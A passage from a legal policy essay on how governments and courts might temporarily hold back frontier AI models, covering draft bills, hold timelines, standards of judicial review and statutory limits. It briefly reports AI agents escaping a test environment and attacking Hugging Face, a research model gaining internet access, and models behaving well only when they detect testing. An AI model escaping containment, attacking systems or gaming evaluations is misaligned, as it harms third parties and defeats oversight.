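Less than two weeks before signing the executive order, President Trump declined to sign an earlier version because he was concerned that it would stifle innovation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found only one substantive difference, that the earlier version allowed 90 days instead of 30. This suggests that concern about delay influenced the figure more than any estimate of how long the tests take. TechTarget questions whether the review will be voluntary in practice for companies that want government contracts.

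A bill sponsored by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would make early access compulsory. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, it would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before launch, and fine those that do not at least $100,000 a day. Both this bill and the executive order set a waiting period for testing that begins before anyone has found a danger. This is a simple way to handle the period when evidence on a new model is insufficient, but its weakness is that the wait is the same whether or not a model worries the testers.

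The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are closer to the provisional measures of trade law. The July text, as drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order after preliminarily determining that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from that request to decide. The order would lapse seven days after the decision or 45 days after taking effect, whichever came first. A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day would therefore be free of the order by day 37 unless a final one had replaced it. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

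A final order would need a full written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on "the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. A final order issued on day 45 would run to day 135, and three full renewals would take it to day 405, which is longer than many frontier models stay at the frontier. The developer could apply to the Secretary at any time to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days.

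Measured against the four conditions in Article 5.7, the bill is strong on review and weak on research. It would not require the Secretary to look for the missing evidence during a hold. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment for the full finding only if the department had already published methods for one. Officials could, but would not have to, order a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment by an independent verification organisation.

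The July text also covers successor models, in a way that is hard to defend given the trade cases. Unless the order said otherwise, it would cover any version made by altering the held model, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. This would stop a developer from making a small change to the held model and releasing it under another name. But if a company trains each model partly on the outputs of the last, its whole next generation could be put on hold without any finding about the new model. Europe's case on the hormone MGA had the same gap. A better rule would hold the successor only for as long as testers need to repeat the original test on it.

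The SAFE AI Act is less definite. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs gave no limit on how long an emergency order could last, and Representative Don Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

OpenAI's pause shows how short a hold can be when its purpose is clear. The company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, which discusses recent proposals from California and Congress, argues that an emergency power is only as effective as the shutdown procedure behind it. But OpenAI's 11-day pause is a poor guide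 for regulators, because the company knew its own systems, needed no permission to inspect them, and decided for itself when they were safe enough. The Commerce Department, working from outside, held two Anthropic models for 18 days in June, and LawAI has criticised the episode for giving Anthropic no due process.

### A timeline for a hold that expires

Suppose that testers see a new hosted model break into a copy of a hospital's network. They do not know whether it can do this reliably or whether its safeguards would stop a criminal from asking it to. A hold that met all four conditions might run like this:

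- Day 0: the regulator orders the developer not to offer the model to the public for 30 days. The order sets out the evidence, the two open questions, the tests that will answer them and the results that would end the hold. Vetted hospitals and security firms can use the model from the start.
- Day 3: the developer gives the testers the model with and without its safeguards. If it is late, the clock stops until it does.
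- Day 20: the testers send their results to the regulator and the developer.
- Day 25: the developer replies and can propose a repair.
- Day 30: the hold ends, unless the regulator has renewed it for up to 30 days on a finding that was not in the first order.
- Day 90: the last possible renewal ends. The regulator must now justify an ordinary restriction with a full assessment, or let the model go.

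A renewal on day 30 might rest on a finding that outsiders got past the safeguards in four attempts out of ten. A statement that the questions were still open would not be enough, because they were already open on day 0.

A search that finds no fault should make a provisional measure harder to renew. In the invented figures from the proportionality example, the model had a 10% chance of a hidden fault, and vetted users had an 80% chance of finding a fault if there was one. There is therefore a 90% chance that there is no fault to find and a 2% chance that there is a fault and the users miss it. If they find nothing in 30 days, the chance that a fault exists falls from 10% to 2 divided by 92, or about 2.2%.

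If a fault in the hosted model would cause $500 million of damage, the remaining expected damage is about $11 million. Another month of testing that caught half of the remaining faults would save about $5.4 million but cost the public $30 million in lost benefits, so the regulator should let the hold expire. If the developer plans to publish the weights, a fault would cause $40 billion of damage and the same month of testing would save about $435 million, which gives the regulator a good reason to ask for it. These figures assume that the testing already done had an 80% chance of finding a fault if one existed. If the model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, a month without finding a fault is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

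### Temporary measures that last

Opponents of provisional measures say that such measures seldom stay provisional, and Europe's treatment of hormones in beef is good evidence for this. The restrictions date from 1981, and the provisional ban of 2003 is still in force 23 years later. The law requires the European Commission to keep looking for information and to review the ban regularly. The European Food Safety Authority examined newer research in 2007 and saw no reason to revise the earlier assessments. The WTO had allowed the United States to impose retaliatory tariffs worth $116.8 million a year, but the ban remained.

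A provisional ban can stay in place without anyone acting in bad faith, since an official who ends it risks the same blame as one who approves a harmful product. A duty to review "within a reasonable period" does little to change this, because a tribunal will rule that the period is over only after somebody sues. The manufacturer may have given up on the product by then.

If officials do nothing, the ban under the hormone law stays in place, but the hold in the timeline above expires. An official who believes that the model is dangerous therefore has a strong reason to get the tests done by day 20. The developer also does not have to prove in court that the regulator has been slow.

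The rule puts the public at risk when the regulator is short of staff, and OpenAI's proposed federal framework has the same weakness. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so a government team able to keep pace with them need not be enormous. A legislature that sets a 30-day limit should pay for enough testers to meet it. Otherwise the limit will let dangerous models be released before testing is finished.

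Automatic renewal would bring back the old problem. An agency could produce a new finding every 90 days by changing a few words in the last one, and under the July text of the FRONTIER Act it would be up to the courts to notice. A fixed maximum, such as the 90 days in the timeline, is cruder but does not require anyone to judge whether a finding is really new.

A hold on release that expires by default suits hosted models but not open weights, because a regulator that missed the deadline by a day would allow a release that nobody can reverse. For open weights, a statute could keep the hold in place until the regulator decides, set a date for the decision, and let the developer ask a court to enforce that date.

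## How closely courts check regulators, and when they order them to act

How well any of these doctrines works depends on how closely judges check the regulator's decision, which lawyers call the standard of review. The EU court upheld the virginiamycin ban after checking only for a manifest error, and judges who weighed the evidence themselves might have struck it down. At the extremes, judges either accept whatever the regulator found or decide the scientific question again from the beginning, which is called *de novo* review. Courts rarely do either with scientific evidence, but they differ in how closely they check it.

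Courts also hear claims that a regulator failed to act. The standard of review matters even more in these cases, because officials can nearly always find a reason to wait.

### A microscope in Munich

EU judges rarely annul a complex technical decision except for a manifest error, which is one they can see from the file without redoing the assessment. In return for this deference, they insist on a careful procedure, a requirement whose leading case concerned a microscope.

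Between 1979 and 1981 the Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese electron microscope. Scientific instruments could enter duty-free unless a European company made an equivalent. German customs at first charged no duty but demanded DM 31,110 in 1982. The European Commission then ruled that a Philips model was equivalent. Germany's Federal Finance Court doubted that EU judges should keep reviewing such rulings so lightly.

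In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the European Court of Justice left the technical judgment to the Commission but held that this discretion makes procedural rights more important. Officials must examine all relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially, hear the person affected, and give adequate reasons. The Commission had done none of this. It admitted that it always followed its group of experts because it had no other information about the instruments, and nothing showed that the experts knew the fields in which the university would use its microscope. The university had no chance to comment, although it knew best what it needed. The Commission had also copied its reasons from an earlier decision.

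Courts check only lightly for manifest error, but they can still catch a bad decision. In 2013 the Commission classified a kind of coal tar pitch, used in electrodes for smelting metal, as highly toxic to aquatic life. It had added up the toxicity of chemicals making up 9.2% of the pitch, as if all of them would dissolve in water. But the file showed that at most 0.0014% of the pitch dissolves. The General Court annulled the classification in 2015, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2017.

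### Nuclear waste and the frontiers of science

American judges normally ask whether an agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency passes this test if it considered the relevant factors and drew a rational connection between the facts and its choice.

The most deferential version of this test comes from a dispute about nuclear waste. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider the environmental effects of each new power plant. To avoid arguing about waste in every licensing case, it adopted a table of standard figures. The table listed leaks from long-term storage as zero, on the assumption that nothing would escape once the waste was sealed in salt beds deep underground. An environmental group sued, and a federal appeals court objected that the zero kept a real uncertainty out of every licensing decision.

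The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

Government lawyers like to quote that line, but O'Connor gave two other reasons. The zero served a limited purpose, and the rest of the table erred on the side of caution by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the site was sealed. The Commission had also held long hearings, published the main uncertainties and referred readers to public staff studies. In one of these, the staff estimated that a meteor large enough to damage a storage site would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years. The Commission was less sure of finding a site,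 calling the evidence "tentative but favorable", and more than forty years later the United States still has no permanent store for the spent fuel from its power plants.

Later that month the Court showed that deference has limits. It set aside the repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

Since then the Court has deferred more to agencies on environmental studies. In 2025 it ruled on a Utah railway that would carry crude oil. Lower-court judges had faulted the federal board that approved the railway for not studying the wells and refineries at either end, but the Court ruled 8–0 that the board deserved "substantial judicial deference" (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025). Earlier cases reserved such deference for scientific and predictive judgments,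 and the new ruling extends it to nearly every choice an agency makes in an environmental study (Columbia Law School, 2025).

In *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, Adler (2021) accepts that there are good arguments for deferring to agencies on science, but doubts that judges should do so when an agency restricts a constitutional right.

### Who reads the statute

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves. The decision overruled *Chevron* (1984), which had required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges still defer to agencies on factfinding and policy choices. Congress can also deliberately give an agency discretion, in which case judges decide where that discretion ends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it.

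According to the National Law Review, the herring and railway rulings don't conflict, because the first is about law and the second is about facts and predictions. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, sees a conflict between the Court's growing hostility to federal agencies and its consistently narrow reading of environmental-review law. Both may be right, because the distinction between law and fact is sound in principle, but judges can often choose whether to treat a dispute as one of law or of fact.

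That choice could decide an AI case. Suppose a statute lets the Commerce Secretary block a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", and officials find that a model can break into hospital networks. A judge would probably accept that finding. But whether "imminent" means within days or within the year is a legal question, which the judge would answer without deferring to the Secretary. The department could therefore lose even if it were right about the model. Legislators who want officials to define such terms should say so in the statute.

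### Respectable science and coherent reasoning

WTO panels check a government's reasoning more closely than American judges usually do, but they may not decide which scientists are right. The WTO Appellate Body set out this rule in *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), an appeal about hormones in beef. The panel had questioned six scientists and, where they disagreed, followed the majority or the opinion it found best supported. Europe complained that the panel had made itself "the jury on the correct science", and won on this point.

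The Appellate Body held that a panel must not ask whether a risk assessment is correct, only whether it is "supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence". A panel has to do four things:

- Identify the science on which the government relied.
- Check that it comes from a qualified and respected source and is rigorous, even if most scientists disagree with it.
- Check that the government's reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the evidence supports its conclusions.
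- Check that the results justify the measure.

The testimony of Dr Cogliano, one of the six scientists, shows the difference this makes. Europe held that no dose of the hormone oestradiol could be called safe, while the United States and Canada held that a safe dose existed. Cogliano said the evidence had demonstrated neither view and that each side was making its own assumption. His testimony is little help to a panel looking for the right answer, but it suggests that Europe's position had some scientific support, and the Appellate Body faulted the panel for not considering this.

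The Appellate Body also found the choice of advisers unfair. Two scientists on whom the panel relied heavily had worked on the international assessments that Europe was disputing. A judge who wanted independent advice on a frontier model would have similar trouble, because many of the people who know most about these models work or have worked for a developer.

Australia later tried to use the 2008 ruling to defend its estimate of the chance of importing fire blight with New Zealand apples. It had reached that estimate, 3.9%, by combining figures for a series of steps between the orchard and the Australian border. Its experts supplied many of the figures from their own judgment, sometimes even when data were available. Australia argued that each figure should stand if it fell within the range that respectable scientists would accept.

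In 2010, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the studies a government uses need only be scientifically respectable, but that its own reasoning from them must be objective and coherent at every step. The government must also document and explain any expert judgment it adds. Several modest faults can together invalidate an assessment, even if none of them would do so alone.

A court that checks only whether each figure in a risk estimate could look reasonable to some expert can miss a large error in the result. In an invented example, officials estimate the risk from a model by multiplying four probabilities: that a criminal group chooses this model (50%), gets past its safeguards (20%), breaks into a hospital (40%), and does serious harm before anyone stops it (50%). The result is 2%. If the first three figures are each twice what they should be, the correct result is 0.25%, so the estimate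 is eight times too high, even though each figure might look reasonable to some expert.

### Judges who cannot run the tests

In the 1976 case on lead in petrol, two American judges had the classic argument about how closely courts should check regulators. Both voted to uphold the limits. David Bazelon thought that "technically illiterate" judges could not reliably check scientific evidence, and should instead make agencies hold open proceedings where critics could challenge it. Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had given judges the job of reviewing these decisions, so they had to learn enough science to do it.

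In the United States, neither side fully won. In 1978, in an earlier round of the nuclear waste dispute, the Supreme Court ruled that judges generally may not impose procedures that statutes do not require, which closed off Bazelon's approach. Bazelon also wrote the appeals court opinion that the Court reversed in 1983. The Munich judgment is much closer to Bazelon's approach, because EU judges allow officials discretion on the condition that they respect the right to a hearing and to reasons. An American developer has to find an equivalent right in a statute or the Constitution.

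The case for courts deferring to regulators on AI is strong. A judge cannot rerun a capability evaluation, which may need weeks of work, a version of the model without safeguards, and a secure network to run it on. Each side's expert would present plausible results, and voters could not remove a judge who chose wrongly between them.

But if judges defer too readily, the other doctrines do little to constrain regulators. A regulator could assert that a risk is more than hypothetical, that its assessment is specific and that nothing milder would work, and no court would test those claims. This is a particular danger for AI, because O'Connor's phrase about predictions at the frontier of science covers almost any claim about a frontier model.

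Judges don't need to run tests themselves to check whether officials tested the model they restricted or an earlier version, whether its safeguards were on, and whether officials answered the developer's objections. In the pitch case, the court only had to compare two percentages. Deference makes more sense on questions that such checks can't settle, such as how much weight to give a model's failure at a task when it may have recognised the test.

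Close review also has fewer drawbacks if a regulator's loss in court does not automatically end the restriction. American judges can send a decision back for better reasons and leave it in force meanwhile, after considering how serious the flaw is and how much disruption cancelling the decision would cause. This is an obvious solution for open weights, because a judge who found the reasons for blocking a release too thin could order the regulator to give new ones within a month and keep the block in place until then.

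### Borrowed evidence and secret criteria

An agency that gets its evidence from developers is in much the same position as the Commission in the microscope case. The judges there objected that nobody with the necessary knowledge had examined the question, not that the Commission had relied on outsiders. An AI regulator that starts from a developer's system card therefore needs staff or advisers who can find its weaknesses.

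This matters most when officials approve a model based on its developer's reassuring results. If a hospital challenges the approval, a judge should ask what analysis the officials added. The nuclear regulators in *Baltimore Gas* had their own staff model the flow of contaminated water from a damaged waste repository. An office that only repeats a developer's conclusions has not used its own expertise, so a judge has no expert judgment to defer to.

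Secret criteria, such as those for deciding which models Executive Order 14409 covers, are harder to reconcile with *Baltimore Gas*. Some secrecy makes sense because a published hacking test could teach people to hack, and developers could train models to pass it. But O'Connor relied on the Commission's public account of its uncertainties, and a judge cannot trace a rational connection between a finding and a criterion that the government will not reveal.

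A judge can read classified papers in private, but then the other side can't point out mistakes in them. The pitch manufacturers could show that the Commission was wrong because they could see its figures.

In security cases, courts have found ways to partly check decisions that rest on secret evidence. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up four wind-farm projects near a naval training area in Oregon. The statute shielded the president's decision from review, but a federal appeals court held in 2014 that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply before the president acted. EU judges go further. In the 2013 case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen over alleged links to terrorism, the Court of Justice held that judges may see secret evidence and that at least one of the stated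 reasons for the freeze must have adequate factual support.

AI regulators could keep the test questions and attack methods secret while publishing the score that triggers a restriction, the model's result and the test's known weaknesses. Courts would have fair reason to defer to a government that disclosed this much, but not to one that announced only that a model had failed. However, some American statutes, including the one behind June's export controls, exempt decisions from ordinary judicial review.

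The bill that senators were negotiating in September would let a company challenge a block on its model in federal court. Stan reported that the negotiators were still arguing about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Who runs the tests would affect the court challenge, because judges have more reason to trust an agency that ran them itself. The bill's text was not public, so it was unclear how closely a court would review a block. If a statute doesn't set a standard of review, judges normally apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require the government to persuade a judge before it could block a model, so there would be no agency decision to defer to.

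### When doing nothing is unlawful

In 1999 a group of organisations asked the Environmental Protection Agency to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003. It said it lacked the power, and that acting would be unwise even if it had the power, partly because the science was uncertain and partly because unilateral limits might weaken the president's bargaining position in climate talks. Massachusetts and other states sued.

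In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the states. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate car emissions that, in its judgment, endanger the public. Justice Stevens, who had also written the benzene opinion, held that the agency therefore had to make that judgment or explain, in terms of the statute, why it could not. It could cite uncertainty as the reason only if the uncertainty was so profound that it prevented a reasoned judgment, and only if the agency said so.

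The Court sent the refusal back to the agency for a lawful answer, but did not order it to limit emissions or even to find that they were dangerous. The agency found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and rules for cars followed. In 2025, under another president, it moved to withdraw the finding.

The ruling depended on a statute that said what the agency "shall" do. Without such a command, American judges seldom interfere. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using unapproved drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts normally cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. In a 2004 case about off-road vehicles on protected land in Utah, the Court added that judges can compel only a specific action that the law requires.

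### Due diligence under international law

International judges have gone further in declaring that governments must take precautions, but they have ordered almost nothing. The Pacific island state of Nauru wanted to sponsor a company to explore the deep seabed for minerals, but worried that it might be liable for damage the company did. At Nauru's suggestion, the International Seabed Authority asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an opinion.

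In February 2011 the tribunal's seabed chamber answered that a sponsoring state must exercise due diligence, which means making serious efforts to prevent damage but not guaranteeing success. Precaution is part of that duty. Where the evidence is incomplete but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", a state that ignores them has not been diligent. This threshold is lower than the one *Pfizer* set for a ban, but the duty it triggers is also modest, because a state can meet it in many ways.

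The full tribunal extended this reasoning to climate change in May 2024, at the request of small island states. It held that greenhouse gas emissions pollute the sea, and that states must take all necessary measures to reduce them under a "stringent" standard of diligence. The International Court of Justice gave its own climate opinion in July 2025, after a campaign at the United Nations led by Vanuatu. It held unanimously that states must use their best efforts to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private companies. A state may have to end its breach, and to compensate an injured state that can prove a sufficient causal link between the breach and its injury.

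All three were advisory opinions. They carry weight in later lawsuits, but the judges had no losing party to order to do anything.

An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, the KlimaSeniorinnen, argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life. Switzerland had not set a national limit on its remaining emissions and had missed its 2020 target. The judges left governments little freedom over whether to set adequate targets but a good deal over how to meet them. They awarded the association €80,000 in costs, did not order any particular measure, and left a committee of European governments to supervise compliance. Two months later, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was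 already doing enough.

Dutch courts issued a firmer order in *Urgenda*, requiring the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld it in 2019. The judges could name a figure because it came from the UN's climate panel and the government had earlier planned a larger cut.

The climate cases would be hard to use against AI because the courts that decided them had decades of research that governments had jointly reviewed and approved. The main scientific dispute was no longer about whether the danger was real. There is no comparable agreement on how likely a frontier model is to cause a catastrophe, and no accepted numerical target that a judge could order a government to meet.

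### Could anyone force a government to restrict a model?

As the law stands in December 2026, a United States court almost certainly could not order an agency to block the release of a frontier model. No federal statute requires an agency to block dangerous models, as the Clean Air Act requires action on air pollution. A citizen who asked the Commerce Department to stop a particular release would be in the same position as the prisoners in *Chaney*. The frontier bills that include a power to block mainly authorize the government to act rather than require it to. Under some of them a developer could sue over a block, but a hospital that feared the model would have to challenge the government's failure to act, which is very hard to do.

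A licensing statute such as the MONITOR Act would change this, because the hospital could ask a court to set aside the approval. The hospital would still need standing, which in federal court requires a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. A general fear that a criminal may one day use a model against it would probably not be enough. A state would have a somewhat better chance, since the majority in *Massachusetts v. EPA* gave states special consideration on standing.

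EU law allows an action against an institution that unlawfully fails to act. The seed company Pioneer won such a case about modified maize, but it was complaining about its own application. Private parties cannot normally use the action to demand a restriction on someone else's product, and the AI Act says that the Commission "may" request one. A member state could bring the case more easily, but would still have to show that the Commission was required to request the restriction.

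Human rights law gives courts a limited way to hold governments responsible for failing to act. In 1993, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum below. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act on a danger it knew about. A government might face a similar claim if it did nothing after its own institute found that an AI model could disable hospital equipment. But the claim would come after people had died, and the usual remedy is money.

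### Suing the developer

People who cannot make a government act can sometimes sue the company instead. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is relying on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against activities that endanger the community. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants an injunction, repayment of losses, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

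OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

Unlike the precaution cases, the suit concerns how OpenAI tested its models, not whether it may release one. The harm has already happened, so the court does not have to predict it. California is suing, not defending a regulatory decision, so the judge owes no deference to its view of the science. The state must prove its case, including its claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

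That claim still brings the suit close to precaution. A company that should have foreseen an attack should have acted before it happened, so a ruling for California would give other developers a reason to be careful even where no regulator requires it. The penalties alone would not give them that reason. They would total $200,000 if the judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, though they could be far higher if every customer whom OpenAI misled counted. An injunction would matter more, because it could require stricter containment for future tests.

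The case may also produce evidence that regulators lack. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about, while the company says it has cooperated. A judge can order a party to hand over documents and punish it for refusing, but too late to prevent the original harm.

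## Statutory power, free speech and trade rules as limits on restricting AI models

A directive let the EU's ministers withdraw authorisation for virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in pig feed, and the withdrawal raised no free speech issue, so the judges could turn directly to the evidence. A US agency that restricts a frontier model may lose before a judge considers any evidence, because Congress never gave it the power or because the First Amendment protects what it restricted. A foreign government may also object that a restriction breaks trade law, where the rules for software differ from those for beef.

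### What Congress has authorised

A US agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. If it exceeds them, a court will set its order aside, even if the danger is real. The European Commission similarly lost the appetite suppressants case because it had no power to order the withdrawals.

Mark and Scher (2025) looked for an existing statute that would let an agency license AI models and found none, as they report in *Governing AI R&D*. Both work for AI safety organisations and want release controls that survive in court, so they had a strong incentive to find one. Aviation and medicines regulators can control AI inside an aircraft or a medical device, but not a general-purpose model that nobody has yet put to a particular use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards but cannot enforce them.

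The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to giving the president power to block a model's release. President Biden relied on it in his 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked before anyone had challenged it in court. But Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defence. It lets the president put government orders ahead of private contracts and punish people who hoard scarce materials. Blocking a release would restrict supply, and model weights are hardly scarce, since anyone who has them can copy them without limit.

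President Trump did not claim a licensing power in Executive Order 14409. Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The Just Security essay *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried.

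Export-control law is the other possible source of statutory power. The Commerce Department used it against Anthropic's models in June, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called its authority to do so "plausible". Even if that is right, the law governs what reaches foreigners, so it is a poor basis for requiring American companies to get a licence before serving American customers.

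### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, American judges require clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. A vague or old phrase is not enough. Similarly, if a head teacher told a caretaker to "keep the building safe", that instruction might cover closing the school for a year, but most people would expect the head to have said so.

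The Supreme Court first rested a decision mainly on the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The agency read this as allowing it to move electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The Court thought reorganising the energy market was too large a step to base on those words.

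In February 2026 the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a president. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, a majority held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency, does not let him impose tariffs. The majority split over whether this followed from the major questions doctrine or from an ordinary reading of the statute, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains.

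Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine. Mondaq's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* concludes from his opinion that neither an emergency nor a connection with foreign affairs relaxes the need for clear authorisation, and both points would matter for AI. But Roberts had no majority for that part of his reasoning, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine does not belong in foreign affairs. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, considers the doctrine's future far from settled.

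The split over the major questions doctrine hardly matters for a general licensing system. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply, given that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. Even a judge who disliked the doctrine would have to find the power in a statute, and no statute mentions approving AI models. The split matters more for an order that holds back one model for a month, because that is a much smaller claim of power and a court might accept it under a broadly worded security statute.

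The best argument that this limit is weaker than it looks is that an agency needs statutory authority to compel a company, but not to ask for its cooperation. When the White House announced its September accord with AI companies, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which usually has little in common with the Center, calls the informal scheme worse than formal licensing because it is obscure and almost impossible to dispute. Officials can therefore influence releases without a statute,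 but if a company refuses and they have to issue an order, they lose in court.

### How a statute would remove the obstacle

Congress can solve the problem by granting the power clearly. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, carried a proposal to create a review agency by statute, on the ground that clear authorisation would be the only durable basis if courts applied the doctrine to AI. Mark and Scher think the statute need not name every measure, but that each measure must clearly fall within the power it grants.

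The draft SAFE AI Act shows how specific a bill can be. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could cap how fast a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Together these powers would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. An agency with only a general instruction to "promote the safety of AI" would have great difficulty defending such a ban.

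Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, though courts have accepted very broad ones. Justice Rehnquist voted against the benzene limit because he thought Congress had not provided one. If Congress told officials only to block the release of "unsafe" models, the statute would invite the same objection.

Rulemaking is also slow. An agency that writes a significant rule normally sends its draft to the White House budget office for up to 90 days, takes public comments for 30 to 60 days, and returns the final version to the budget office for up to 90 more. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule or answer the comments. If Epoch AI's estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's lead is right, a rule written in response to that model could arrive after others had caught up. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt the agency from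 some of these steps. Agencies can already skip public comment for good cause, and a federal appeals court allowed the aviation regulator to do so for a 2003 rule about pilots who might be security risks.

State legislatures do not need Congress to grant them power. California could in principle require a licence for frontier models under its general power to protect public safety. Congress could override that requirement, however, and companies would argue that one state was regulating the national market.

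The EU has already passed the legislation that the US lacks, so a developer could dispute whether the European Commission had met the AI Act's conditions for restricting a model, but not whether the power exists. European law has its own version of the American concern about agencies deciding major questions. The EU treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a subject for legislators, who may let the Commission adjust only the rest. Under the AI Act, for example, the Commission may update the computing threshold for models with systemic risk, but it could not use that power to create a licensing system. *Taking Legality Seriously* (Bloch and Katz, 2026) finds near-exact analogues of the major questions doctrine in many legal systems, though it criticises the American version for lacking clarity, consistency and limits.

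In the United States, this limit therefore blocks a compulsory licensing system until Congress enacts one. After that it affects only the drafting.

### When computer code is speech

The First Amendment bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". It binds Congress as well as agencies, so a new statute would not remove this limit. The argument that the First Amendment protects AI models starts with two 1990s disputes over encryption, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it.

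Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code, the text programmers write and read, with a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed a licence because posting the code online would let foreigners obtain it. Bernstein sued, arguing that the rules stopped him from teaching and discussing his own work. In 1996 a federal district court agreed that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for him. The panel stressed that its ruling was narrow and did not cover all software. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Other courts may therefore find *Bernstein* persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

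Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. A trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that encryption code is mainly functional. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it held that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

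That second holding has mattered more than the first. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped the publisher Eric Corley from posting a program that removed copy protection from DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but reasoned that the law targeted what the program did to a DVD, regardless of what it communicated to readers. Mark and Scher cite similar results, including cases about stock-trading software and files for 3D-printed guns. Courts disagreed about whether the software was speech, but usually let the government regulate what it did.

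### From source code to model weights

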